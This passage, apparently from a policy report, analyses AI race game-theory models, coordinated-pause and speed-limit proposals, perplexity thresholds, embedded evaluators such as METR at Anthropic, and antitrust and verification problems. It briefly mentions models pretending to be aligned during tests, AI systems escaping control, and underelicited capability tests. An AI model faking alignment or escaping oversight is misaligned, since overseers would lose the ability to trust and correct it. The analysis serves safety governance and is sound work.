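Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a great deal by reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of failures. If so, a government can increase the share of that cost that companies bear without dictating how fast they develop their products.

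They list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other side's cooperation, and a larger loss when neither cooperates. Trust makes no difference in the two-company example at a share of 30 percent, because releasing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to hold back. It matters only when the best choice depends on what the rival does.

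The argument also assumes that being early is valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They offer their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. If customers lost during a delay soon came back, the 500 in the example would be smaller, and a company might hold back its release at a share well below 50 percent.

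### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, whereas a company in the example either tests or doesn't. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

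The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. If no team knows anyone's ability, each chooses the safety level

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which their abilities vary. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and e at one half, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

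More teams make matters worse because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equal teams, each expects to win one time in five, so its low safety level makes no difference the other four times. But cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if the teams learn either their own abilities or one another's. A leading team cuts its precautions to stay ahead if it can see that a rival is close behind, but doesn't need to if it can see that the gap is wide.

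This result seems to weaken the case for companies sharing more about their progress. But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if the rival doesn't.

### A disaster that would ruin every company

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. In their model, each company can change its speed of development at any moment, from a full pause to top speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced company's models get ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

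There are three possible outcomes:

- If the risk is low, the companies race, and they can't sustain a safe pace together.
- If it is moderate, they may either race or keep to the pace of safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, racing regardless stops being an equilibrium, because even a company facing a determined racer gains by slowing down for a while.

The boundaries depend on how much profit a company gains from its own progress, how much it loses from its rival's, and how quickly safety improves. In one illustration, in abstract units, the moderate range runs from 0.5 to 1 and the actual risk is 0.9. Both companies would prefer the safe pace. Yet a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too, a loss of about 1.5 percent. The leader would slow down if it expected the rival to stop racing after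 catching up. In this range, trust matters, and credible promises from both companies might be enough without fines.

Secrecy makes promises harder to keep. If a company can see only the models its rival has released, the rival can race in private before anyone notices. Suppose safety advances at half the companies' top speed and new models stay hidden for six months. A company that breaks the agreement will have a lead equal to three months of work at top speed by the time its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the moderate range, companies may be able to keep a safe pace if the lag is short but not if it is too long. They suggest that embedded evaluators would help by making internal progress visible earlier. In their model, information about a rival's conduct is useful because a company can respond to it, whereas the teams in the 2013 model could only be alarmed by it.

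The companies in this model slow down because a disaster would destroy them as well. That assumption may fit a loss of control over a very powerful system, but it doesn't fit a cyberattack that a customer carries out with an AI system while the developer stays in business. Fudenberg and Koh note that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if companies also counted losses to society.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one company achieves by slowing down alone. In his model, three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Arriving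 early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

Gan measures the incentive as a hurdle, the reduction in danger needed to persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Under a rule that binds all three laboratories, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, which is the cost of receiving profits later. When the laboratories race, the hurdle rises by 0.5 percentage points because each ignores most of the shared danger, and by another 7.5 because they are competing for the prize. A racing laboratory therefore rejects many delays that would benefit all three.

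In the main scenario, the three laboratories race through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the laboratories lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. If one laboratory adopts that rule alone, its rivals slow down only partly, cutting the share of computing they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule.

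This result also partly supports a company holding back on its own. A fall from 75 to 57 percent would be very valuable, and the result contradicts the fear that rivals would speed up to exploit a company's restraint. Whether rivals speed up depends on the size of the prize and the number of laboratories. With three laboratories, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four, the threshold is eight times.

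The common rule is also far stricter than anything Amodei has proposed. It leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a complete halt. Gan calculated the best common rule that delays the final stage by no more than 12 months. The chance of catastrophe under that rule is 47 percent, only somewhat lower than when a single laboratory stops almost completely.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and it has no penalties. In the model, if the accord led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for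 safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories would undo part of the benefit by racing harder, but better safety work at all of them would still reduce the danger slightly more than one laboratory stopping almost completely.

Gan's model partly assumes how strong the contest is. Gan supposed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the value of the prize high enough to produce that behaviour. He acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common hurdle comes from the contest. If the race to the final stage takes less than about 13 months, no value for the prize makes the model fit.

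### Promises with penalties attached

A voluntary agreement with penalties might be a compromise if restraint by one company helps somewhat and restraint by all helps much more. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) test such an agreement in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Their model builds on the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development costs more and takes longer, while unsafe development carries a risk of losing everything.

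If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the chance of losing everything. If that chance is below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for both the developer and the group. If it is above 78 percent, safety is better for both. Between those levels, the group would gain from safety but developers tend to take risks, which is the same dilemma as in the two-company example.

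Punishing everyone who takes risks helps in the middle zone, but it suppresses useful innovation in the low zone. A regulator could avoid this only by knowing in advance which zone an industry is in. In Han and colleagues' model, developers instead choose whether to sign a pledge, and only those who sign and then cheat are punished. The pledge binds two developers only if both have signed. A signatory competing with a company that hasn't signed also develops unsafely, so a company can't take advantage of signatories' caution by refusing to sign.

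In the simulations, developers who openly take risks prevail when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, those who sign a pledge and punish cheats prevail. At higher risks, safe developers prevail without a pledge. Punishment slows the cheat's development and, to some extent, the punisher's. The pledge works well when punishing slows the punisher much less than the cheat, but some cheats survive when it slows both equally. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results, though halving the penalty weakens the effect in the middle range.

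These findings don't transfer directly to existing promises. The White House accord has signatories but no penalties, which are what keep cheats out in the simulations. It is also hard to imagine how one company could slow down another's research as a punishment. A court could impose a fine, but then the pledge would be closer to a contract or a law than to a voluntary commitment. In this model, an unsafe developer risks only its own gains. If outsiders could also be hurt, open risk-taking would be good for everyone under a narrower range of conditions, and the freedom to refuse the pledge would look less attractive. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, acknowledges that its models treat all development as either safe or unsafe.

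### How people play the game

Real decision-makers may not calculate the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race for at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Each round, players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

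*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to language models and to more than two companies. It points out that Unsafe is the better choice in any single round because the penalty comes only at the end, so a player who looks only one move ahead will always choose it.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered before the experiment. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, the clearest was that people copied their opponents. If a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80 percent. People who had fallen behind also tended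 to take more risks than those ahead, but this pattern is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis.

If executives behave like the players, a company that visibly holds back a model makes it a little easier for its rival to do the same, and one that rushes makes its rival more likely to rush. This would support both camps, because it gives value to a unilateral example and to an agreement that lets everyone start cautiously. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful when their mistakes would harm strangers.

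### Where the assumptions matter

In most of these models, the rivals are equal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player race model, lists this as a limitation. Suppose that one company in the example is well ahead and has loyal customers. It might lose only 250 by holding alone, and gain only 150 by releasing alone because it already has most of the market. Even with a 30 percent share of the harm, it would then do better to hold, whatever its rival did. A secure leader can therefore hold back at a smaller loss than its closest competitors, so one leader's restraint is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry would do.

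An agreement can also fail because a third company stays outside it. The two members lose only 100 each by holding back together because customers have no better alternative. If an outsider took enough customers to raise that loss above 300, both members would be better off abandoning the agreement and releasing. The worry about China is a larger version of this problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that such a race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing is against a player's own interest because it makes an opponent more likely to race.

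The example also assumes that both companies know the expected harm. Suppose a company bears 60 percent of the harm, which is enough to make holding worthwhile, but believes the harm is 600 when it is really 1,000. It expects to bear 360, less than the 500 it would lose by waiting, so it releases. Askell and colleagues similarly note that a company may fail to cooperate without meaning to because it hasn't foreseen the effects of spending too little on safety. The unilateral route therefore depends on good testing as well as strong incentives.

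Companies release many models, and repetition generally makes cooperation easier. If each company in the example matches its rival's behaviour from then on, a company that breaks an agreement gains 200 now and loses 200 at every later release. Holding back a release is worthwhile as long as a company values the next release at least half as much as the present one. Askell and colleagues therefore think that examples with a single decision probably make the problem look worse than it is, but they add that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single decision. A company that expects its next model to decide who wins the race has little reason to fear retaliation.

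Finally, the example leaves out what users lose by waiting. If both companies hold, they prevent 2,000 of expected harm and lose 200 between them. Society gains only if users lose less than 1,800 from the delay, and they might lose more if the model speeds up the search for new medicines. An agreement to hold would then be harmful even if it worked perfectly. Competition authorities have another reason to be suspicious, because companies lose little by holding together precisely when customers can't go elsewhere.

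In these models, a company will hold back alone if it bears most of the harm, loses few customers by waiting, or expects its rivals to follow. The models don't show how often real companies meet these conditions, and none of the papers measures what share of the harm an AI company would pay for or how many customers it would lose in a three-month delay. The results are sensitive to such inputs. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race from 75 to 25 percent, the common rule's advantage over racing shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

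## How a collective slowdown would have to work

In the economic models, a common rule is a number that every company obeys. A real rule needs a trigger, a scope, a length, a way to check compliance, a penalty and a condition for starting again. The 2023 open letter specified a scope and a length but no way to check compliance. Later designs are more detailed, but each still leaves gaps.

### Pausing when a test finds danger

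Later in 2023 the policy researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in *Coordinated Pausing*, that a dangerous test result at one company should stop related work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause related work of their own.
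4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks without human help. It stops training and tells its rivals, who stop any work likely to give their own models the same ability. Other work continues. Each laboratory resumes the paused work once it can show, for instance, that its safeguards prevent customers from using the ability.

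Under this scheme, companies pause because of test results rather than forecasts, and the pause has no fixed end date but lasts until the safeguards are good enough. A company that doesn't want to stop can therefore test less thoroughly. A company that is behind may also have to halt because of a model it didn't build, which gives it a reason to dispute the result.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI developers could coordinate a pause. In the loosest version, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In another, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could also let a single auditor test everyone's models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. An auditor has an advantage over a plain agreement because rivals wouldn't have to send one another their test results.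 Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but single out competition law as an obstacle.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 is closest to the legal version. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives his five principles in some detail:

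- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government bodies or licensed independent organisations test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors work inside each company with access like that of its employees.
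- **Speed limits.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to make future models more capable.
- **Pacing.** The authorities can stop the training or use of an extremely capable model that does not meet safety standards.

The speed limit is the most novel of these. Amodei, quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, says it would apply to a frontier model with substantially higher capabilities, and that the responsible agency could extend the wait considerably. NTV reports that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. The wait restricts only one use of the model, so a company could still sell it if it satisfied the other rules.

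An example with invented numbers shows how much time such a rule would gain. Suppose a laboratory has a new model, and developing the one after it requires 12 units of research. The laboratory completes one unit a month with its old model and two with the new one. If it can use the new model immediately, it finishes in six months. If it must wait 90 days, it completes three units in the first three months and the remaining nine in the next four and a half, so it finishes about six weeks later. If the new model speeds up research by only 20 percent, the same wait delays the laboratory by about two weeks.

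The rule therefore slows companies most when AI speeds up their research most, which is the situation Amodei fears. But it can never delay a model by more than the wait itself. At six weeks per model, gaining the extra year Amodei wants would take eight generations of models, unless the agency extended the waits. To gain more time than that, he would need the fifth principle, which could stop a model altogether.

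Laboratories might also find ways around the wait. A laboratory could train a series of slightly better models, none of them "substantially" more capable than the last. It could also classify capabilities research as safety work, since a model that writes better software for alignment experiments will often write better software for training too. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a substantial improvement and what counts as safety work, and inspect how researchers used the model.

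Amodei had already outlined the fifth principle in September. According to NDTV Profit, he suggested checkpoints based on capability. Once a model reached a defined level, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. He also considered limiting the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI, but thought companies could evade such limits more easily than tests of a model's behaviour.

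The writer thezvi supports Amodei's first two principles but doubts that they would have much effect. He wants independent audits of risk assessments but cannot see how a law could require a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and has a separate safety policy. He has a similar objection to compulsory testing, because the large laboratories already test their models and the tests often have no consequences. Amodei would address this by giving the government authority to block models it considers unsafe, a power that Common Dreams includes in its summary of the plan.

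### A limit measured by perplexity

Eight days before Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a numerical trigger in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He asked developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

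Researchers calculate perplexity from a model's predictions. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The geometric mean of these numbers, which is the fourth root of their product, is about 0.35. Perplexity is one divided by that, or about 2.83, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token in the passage a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

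Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. The natural logarithm is 1.04 for the weaker model in the example and 0.69 for the better one. Pachocki puts log-perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

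That uncertainty is Pachocki's main argument for using perplexity. Developers can't write a test for an ability nobody has foreseen, and they learn little from ordinary benchmarks once models score near the maximum. The perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen a long way since GPT-3.5, though not with every model, and developers can measure it during pre-training. Pachocki also fears that, as early as 2027, AI could produce a burst of pre-training improvements too fast for alignment and monitoring work to keep up with. A limit on perplexity would apply during pre-training, before the company had a finished model to test.

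But a low score can mislead people about a model's abilities. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture progress after pre-training, including the sometimes very large gains from having a model reason in writing before it answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which the company released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A limit a little beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2.

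The way a company splits text into tokens also changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 20 in natural-logarithm units. A model that splits the passage into 20 tokens has a log-perplexity of 20/20, or 1.0, while one that splits it into 25 has a log-perplexity of 20/25, or 0.8. A company could therefore use larger tokens to make its model appear to stay within a limit. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which converts the error to bits and divides it by the number of bytes in the text. If each character takes up one byte, both models score 0.29.

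The choice of text also matters, because OpenAI measured its models on an internal collection of computer code, and a model trained on more code may score better without being more capable in general. Diario TI points out that outsiders can't check the figures without the data. According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but grants that it's possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

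Text also contains an unknown amount of randomness that no model can predict, which sets a minimum for perplexity. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in ability. Successive limits would so have to be closer together, though nobody knows exactly how close. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* separately cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

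These objections are strongest against a rule based only on a single score, which Pachocki does not propose. Companies could still use perplexity to notice when a model has changed sharply and needs more testing. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies also use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so their scores are comparable.

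Altman and Brockman turned Pachocki's idea into a broader principle on 30 November. They argued that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI therefore proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

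This goes further than a check for dangerous behaviour, because it could hold back a model that had passed every safety test. It is also harder to measure. Perplexity compares a model's predictions with a text, so it can't measure how far the model exceeds human understanding. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that crossed it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* relays a similar criticism from Reuters, that Pachocki's post specifies neither the milestone nor how to measure it.

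Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but when Pachocki's post appeared, thezvi complained that it had not named a concrete alternative metric.

| | Coordinated pausing | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's shared limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | A model is substantially more capable, or fails safety standards | A model reaches an agreed level of perplexity and other measures |
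| Scope | Related work at every participating developer | Use of the model to improve successors; training or use if it fails standards | Development beyond the limit |
| Length and restart | Until developers reach safety thresholds | 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend; otherwise until the model meets standards | Until monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Checking | Developers, a shared auditor or the state | Public or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
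| Penalty | Public pressure, the terms of an agreement or the law | The authorities block the model | Not specified |

### What evaluators inside a company can see

A company can finish training a model and use it for months before outsiders know it exists, so nobody could enforce a waiting period or a limit on training without someone inside the company. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the main way to verify any commitment to pacing. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

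Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six employees of METR, the non-profit evaluator, received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's staff may talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

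METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove details in a few narrow categories that the company defined beforehand. But METR may say publicly that it has removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026).

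Most outside assessors get less. Anthropic has three tiers, and METR is alone in the highest. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish freely. Infobae also lists the four conditions that Anthropic sets for anyone who evaluates frontier models:

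- enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is pretending to be aligned;
- financial and operational independence from the company;
- access to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work;
- freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

By these standards, the lower-tier reviews fall short on publication. METR's access should be enough to check a waiting period, since an evaluator who can see internal tools can find out which model researchers are using. A limit on perplexity would be harder to check because Anthropic treats information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains scores equivalent to those OpenAI published, though he has no inside information. METR could in principle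 confirm that a company was within a limit without publishing its score, but the public would then have to trust METR.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice, he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory because reading its internal documents would take up most of their time. Krell's company sells security services, so he has some interest in more auditing, but his point about numbers is hard to dismiss. Anthropic also isn't legally required to keep METR, as banks are to keep their examiners.

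A shared limit needs evaluators at every participating company, since METR's staff at Anthropic can't tell whether Google is keeping to it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. The evaluators would also have to use the same definitions, or two companies could both pass while doing different things. Having more evaluators would make penalties easier to set, since a smaller fine is enough to deter violations when detection is more likely.

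### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements between rivals to delay their products. Companies run less legal risk by discussing how to test a model for biological dangers than by agreeing not to release anything before a set date. The most effective forms of pacing are therefore among the hardest to arrange privately.

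Amodei suggested in September that governments might have to bring the companies together and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit. Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption, but he and Amodei were partly talking about different measures. A company can admit auditors and write safety cases by itself, but it can't set a limit that binds its competitors. Altman said government support was most clearly needed for international coordination, The Free Press Journal reports.

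Companies could reduce the legal problem without a general exemption. If Congress set the limit, each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI asked for something similar on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. Under Alaga and Schuett's auditor version, rivals would share less with one another, but their promise to pause together would still be an agreement. Companies can also publish measurements without agreeing on anything, as OpenAI and Microsoft have done.

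Any antitrust exemption would have to be narrow. If it covered shared tests, incident reports and thresholds but excluded prices, customers and ordinary product launches, companies would find it harder to use safety as a cover for a cartel. Critics who call the request for an exemption a ruse would still object that the companies themselves decide what counts as dangerous. Having a public agency set the thresholds would partly answer that objection.

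Securities law can also limit what companies share. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and thezvi reports that it must observe a quiet period until 14 December. He thinks this may prevent the company from publishing perplexity scores to match OpenAI's. Investors could also ask why any such scores were missing from its registration statement.

### Companies and models outside the agreement

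Companies that slow down under an agreement risk losing customers to those that stay outside it. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If companies in an agreement have clauses like that, a release by one company outside it can lead them to relax their precautions.

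Amodei proposes making the rules compulsory. According to NTV, he argues, citing aviation and pharmaceuticals as examples, that one company outside the rules can endanger the public even if most others behave well.

The choice of limit also affects who will want to join. Under a waiting period, every company loses roughly the same number of days, so the leader stays ahead. Under a fixed ceiling, such as a perplexity score, the leader stops first and the others continue until they reach the same level. Companies that are behind have reason to favor a ceiling because it removes much of the leader's advantage. If an outsider then passes the ceiling, the members must either let it lead or abandon the limit. For an agreement to work, they would have to decide in advance what to do in that case, which OpenAI's proposal doesn't address.

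Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, cause a different problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether their developers would accept a shared cap on perplexity. Such a cap would be easier to verify for these models, since anyone who has the base model's weights can measure its perplexity on a chosen text. But once the weights are public, no regulator can impose a 90-day wait on everyone who holds a copy. Any limit would have to apply before publication, when the company still controls the model, so developers of open-weight models would need evaluators or compulsory tests at least as much as developers of closed models.

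### Checking on another country

Verification is even harder between governments. Amodei's September essay, as summarised by NDTV Profit, sets out four levels of international cooperation. At the lowest level, countries would ban certain uses, such as developing biological weapons with AI. They could then require safety assessments before release, limit how far AI may improve itself and, eventually, restrict the overall pace of development. He considers the two lower levels more achievable than a worldwide slowdown. If countries agreed to limit the pace, one that secretly broke the agreement could shift the balance of power.

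Checks also become weaker at the higher levels. Inspectors can count chips and monitor a large data centre's electricity supply, but they can't see from outside whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. To verify a limit on self-improvement, they would need to know what researchers were doing with their models. Neither government seems likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading laboratories.

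Limits on computing power would also become less effective over time. thezvi quotes a METR employee, who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity, as saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If so, a country that kept to an agreed number of chips could still build steadily more capable models. Inspectors would have to lower the limit as methods improved, but they might not know about methods developed in secret.

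OpenAI has asked for an international organisation to help coordinate a slowdown. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki said it should enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted by The Decoder. No such organisation yet has the power to make a company slow down.

### What companies and governments have agreed so far

By the start of December 2026, no two frontier companies had announced an agreement to stop or slow the same work at the same time. The delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were separate decisions. The existing collective steps are a petition, a voluntary accord and a diplomatic channel.

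The petition, "Pacing the Frontier", is a July 2026 letter from employees on keeping open an option to buy time. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which led to much discussion of when one would be prudent. A copy of the signatory list made on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's employees account for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. Pachocki signed four months before he proposed his own limit. The letter shows considerable support inside the laboratories, especially at Anthropic, but employees can't commit their employers.

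Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which had made commitments to the White House in 2023. The accord has four layers of control. In the first and most specific, companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the controls work, and a board committee receives their reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

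*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests, so two companies could satisfy the accord with very different levels of scrutiny. The accord has no trigger for a slowdown, and because it is only a voluntary statement, it can't exempt anyone from competition law.

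Both camps could sign the accord because its text leans toward company control. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. However, the accord doesn't require that outside auditors have anything like an employee's access.

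The more collective part of the accord is a promise to meet regularly and establish shared standards and best practices. Altman thinks these meetings could discuss perplexity, according to thezvi. The signatories also acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The accord could become the kind of arrangement Alaga and Schuett described if the signatories agreed on a common test and a threshold, but they have announced neither so far.

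Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that its call to pace frontier AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", thezvi reports.

In September, when Trump received China's leader on a state visit, the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House also took steps to encourage further cooperation. Either government could use the hotline to warn the other about an AI system that has escaped control, or to reassure it that an attack was an accident. The hotline does not limit what companies in either country may train or release.

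## How companies decide whether a model is ready for release

No shared limit yet binds the frontier companies, so each decides whether to release a model by its own rules, mainly those in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by the spring of 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and OpenAI began rewriting its own, the Preparedness Framework, because models were approaching levels of ability that had seemed distant when the companies wrote the first editions.

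### From the first test to the launch

A release decision starts with tests of what the model can do. Testers have to draw out its full ability, because a real attacker will try more than once. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A company that scored only single attempts would therefore badly underestimate the danger. Anthropic (2026) reports that when it reviewed its own work in 2024, it found that some tests had not included repeated attempts or had not let the model reason in writing before answering. The company thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much.

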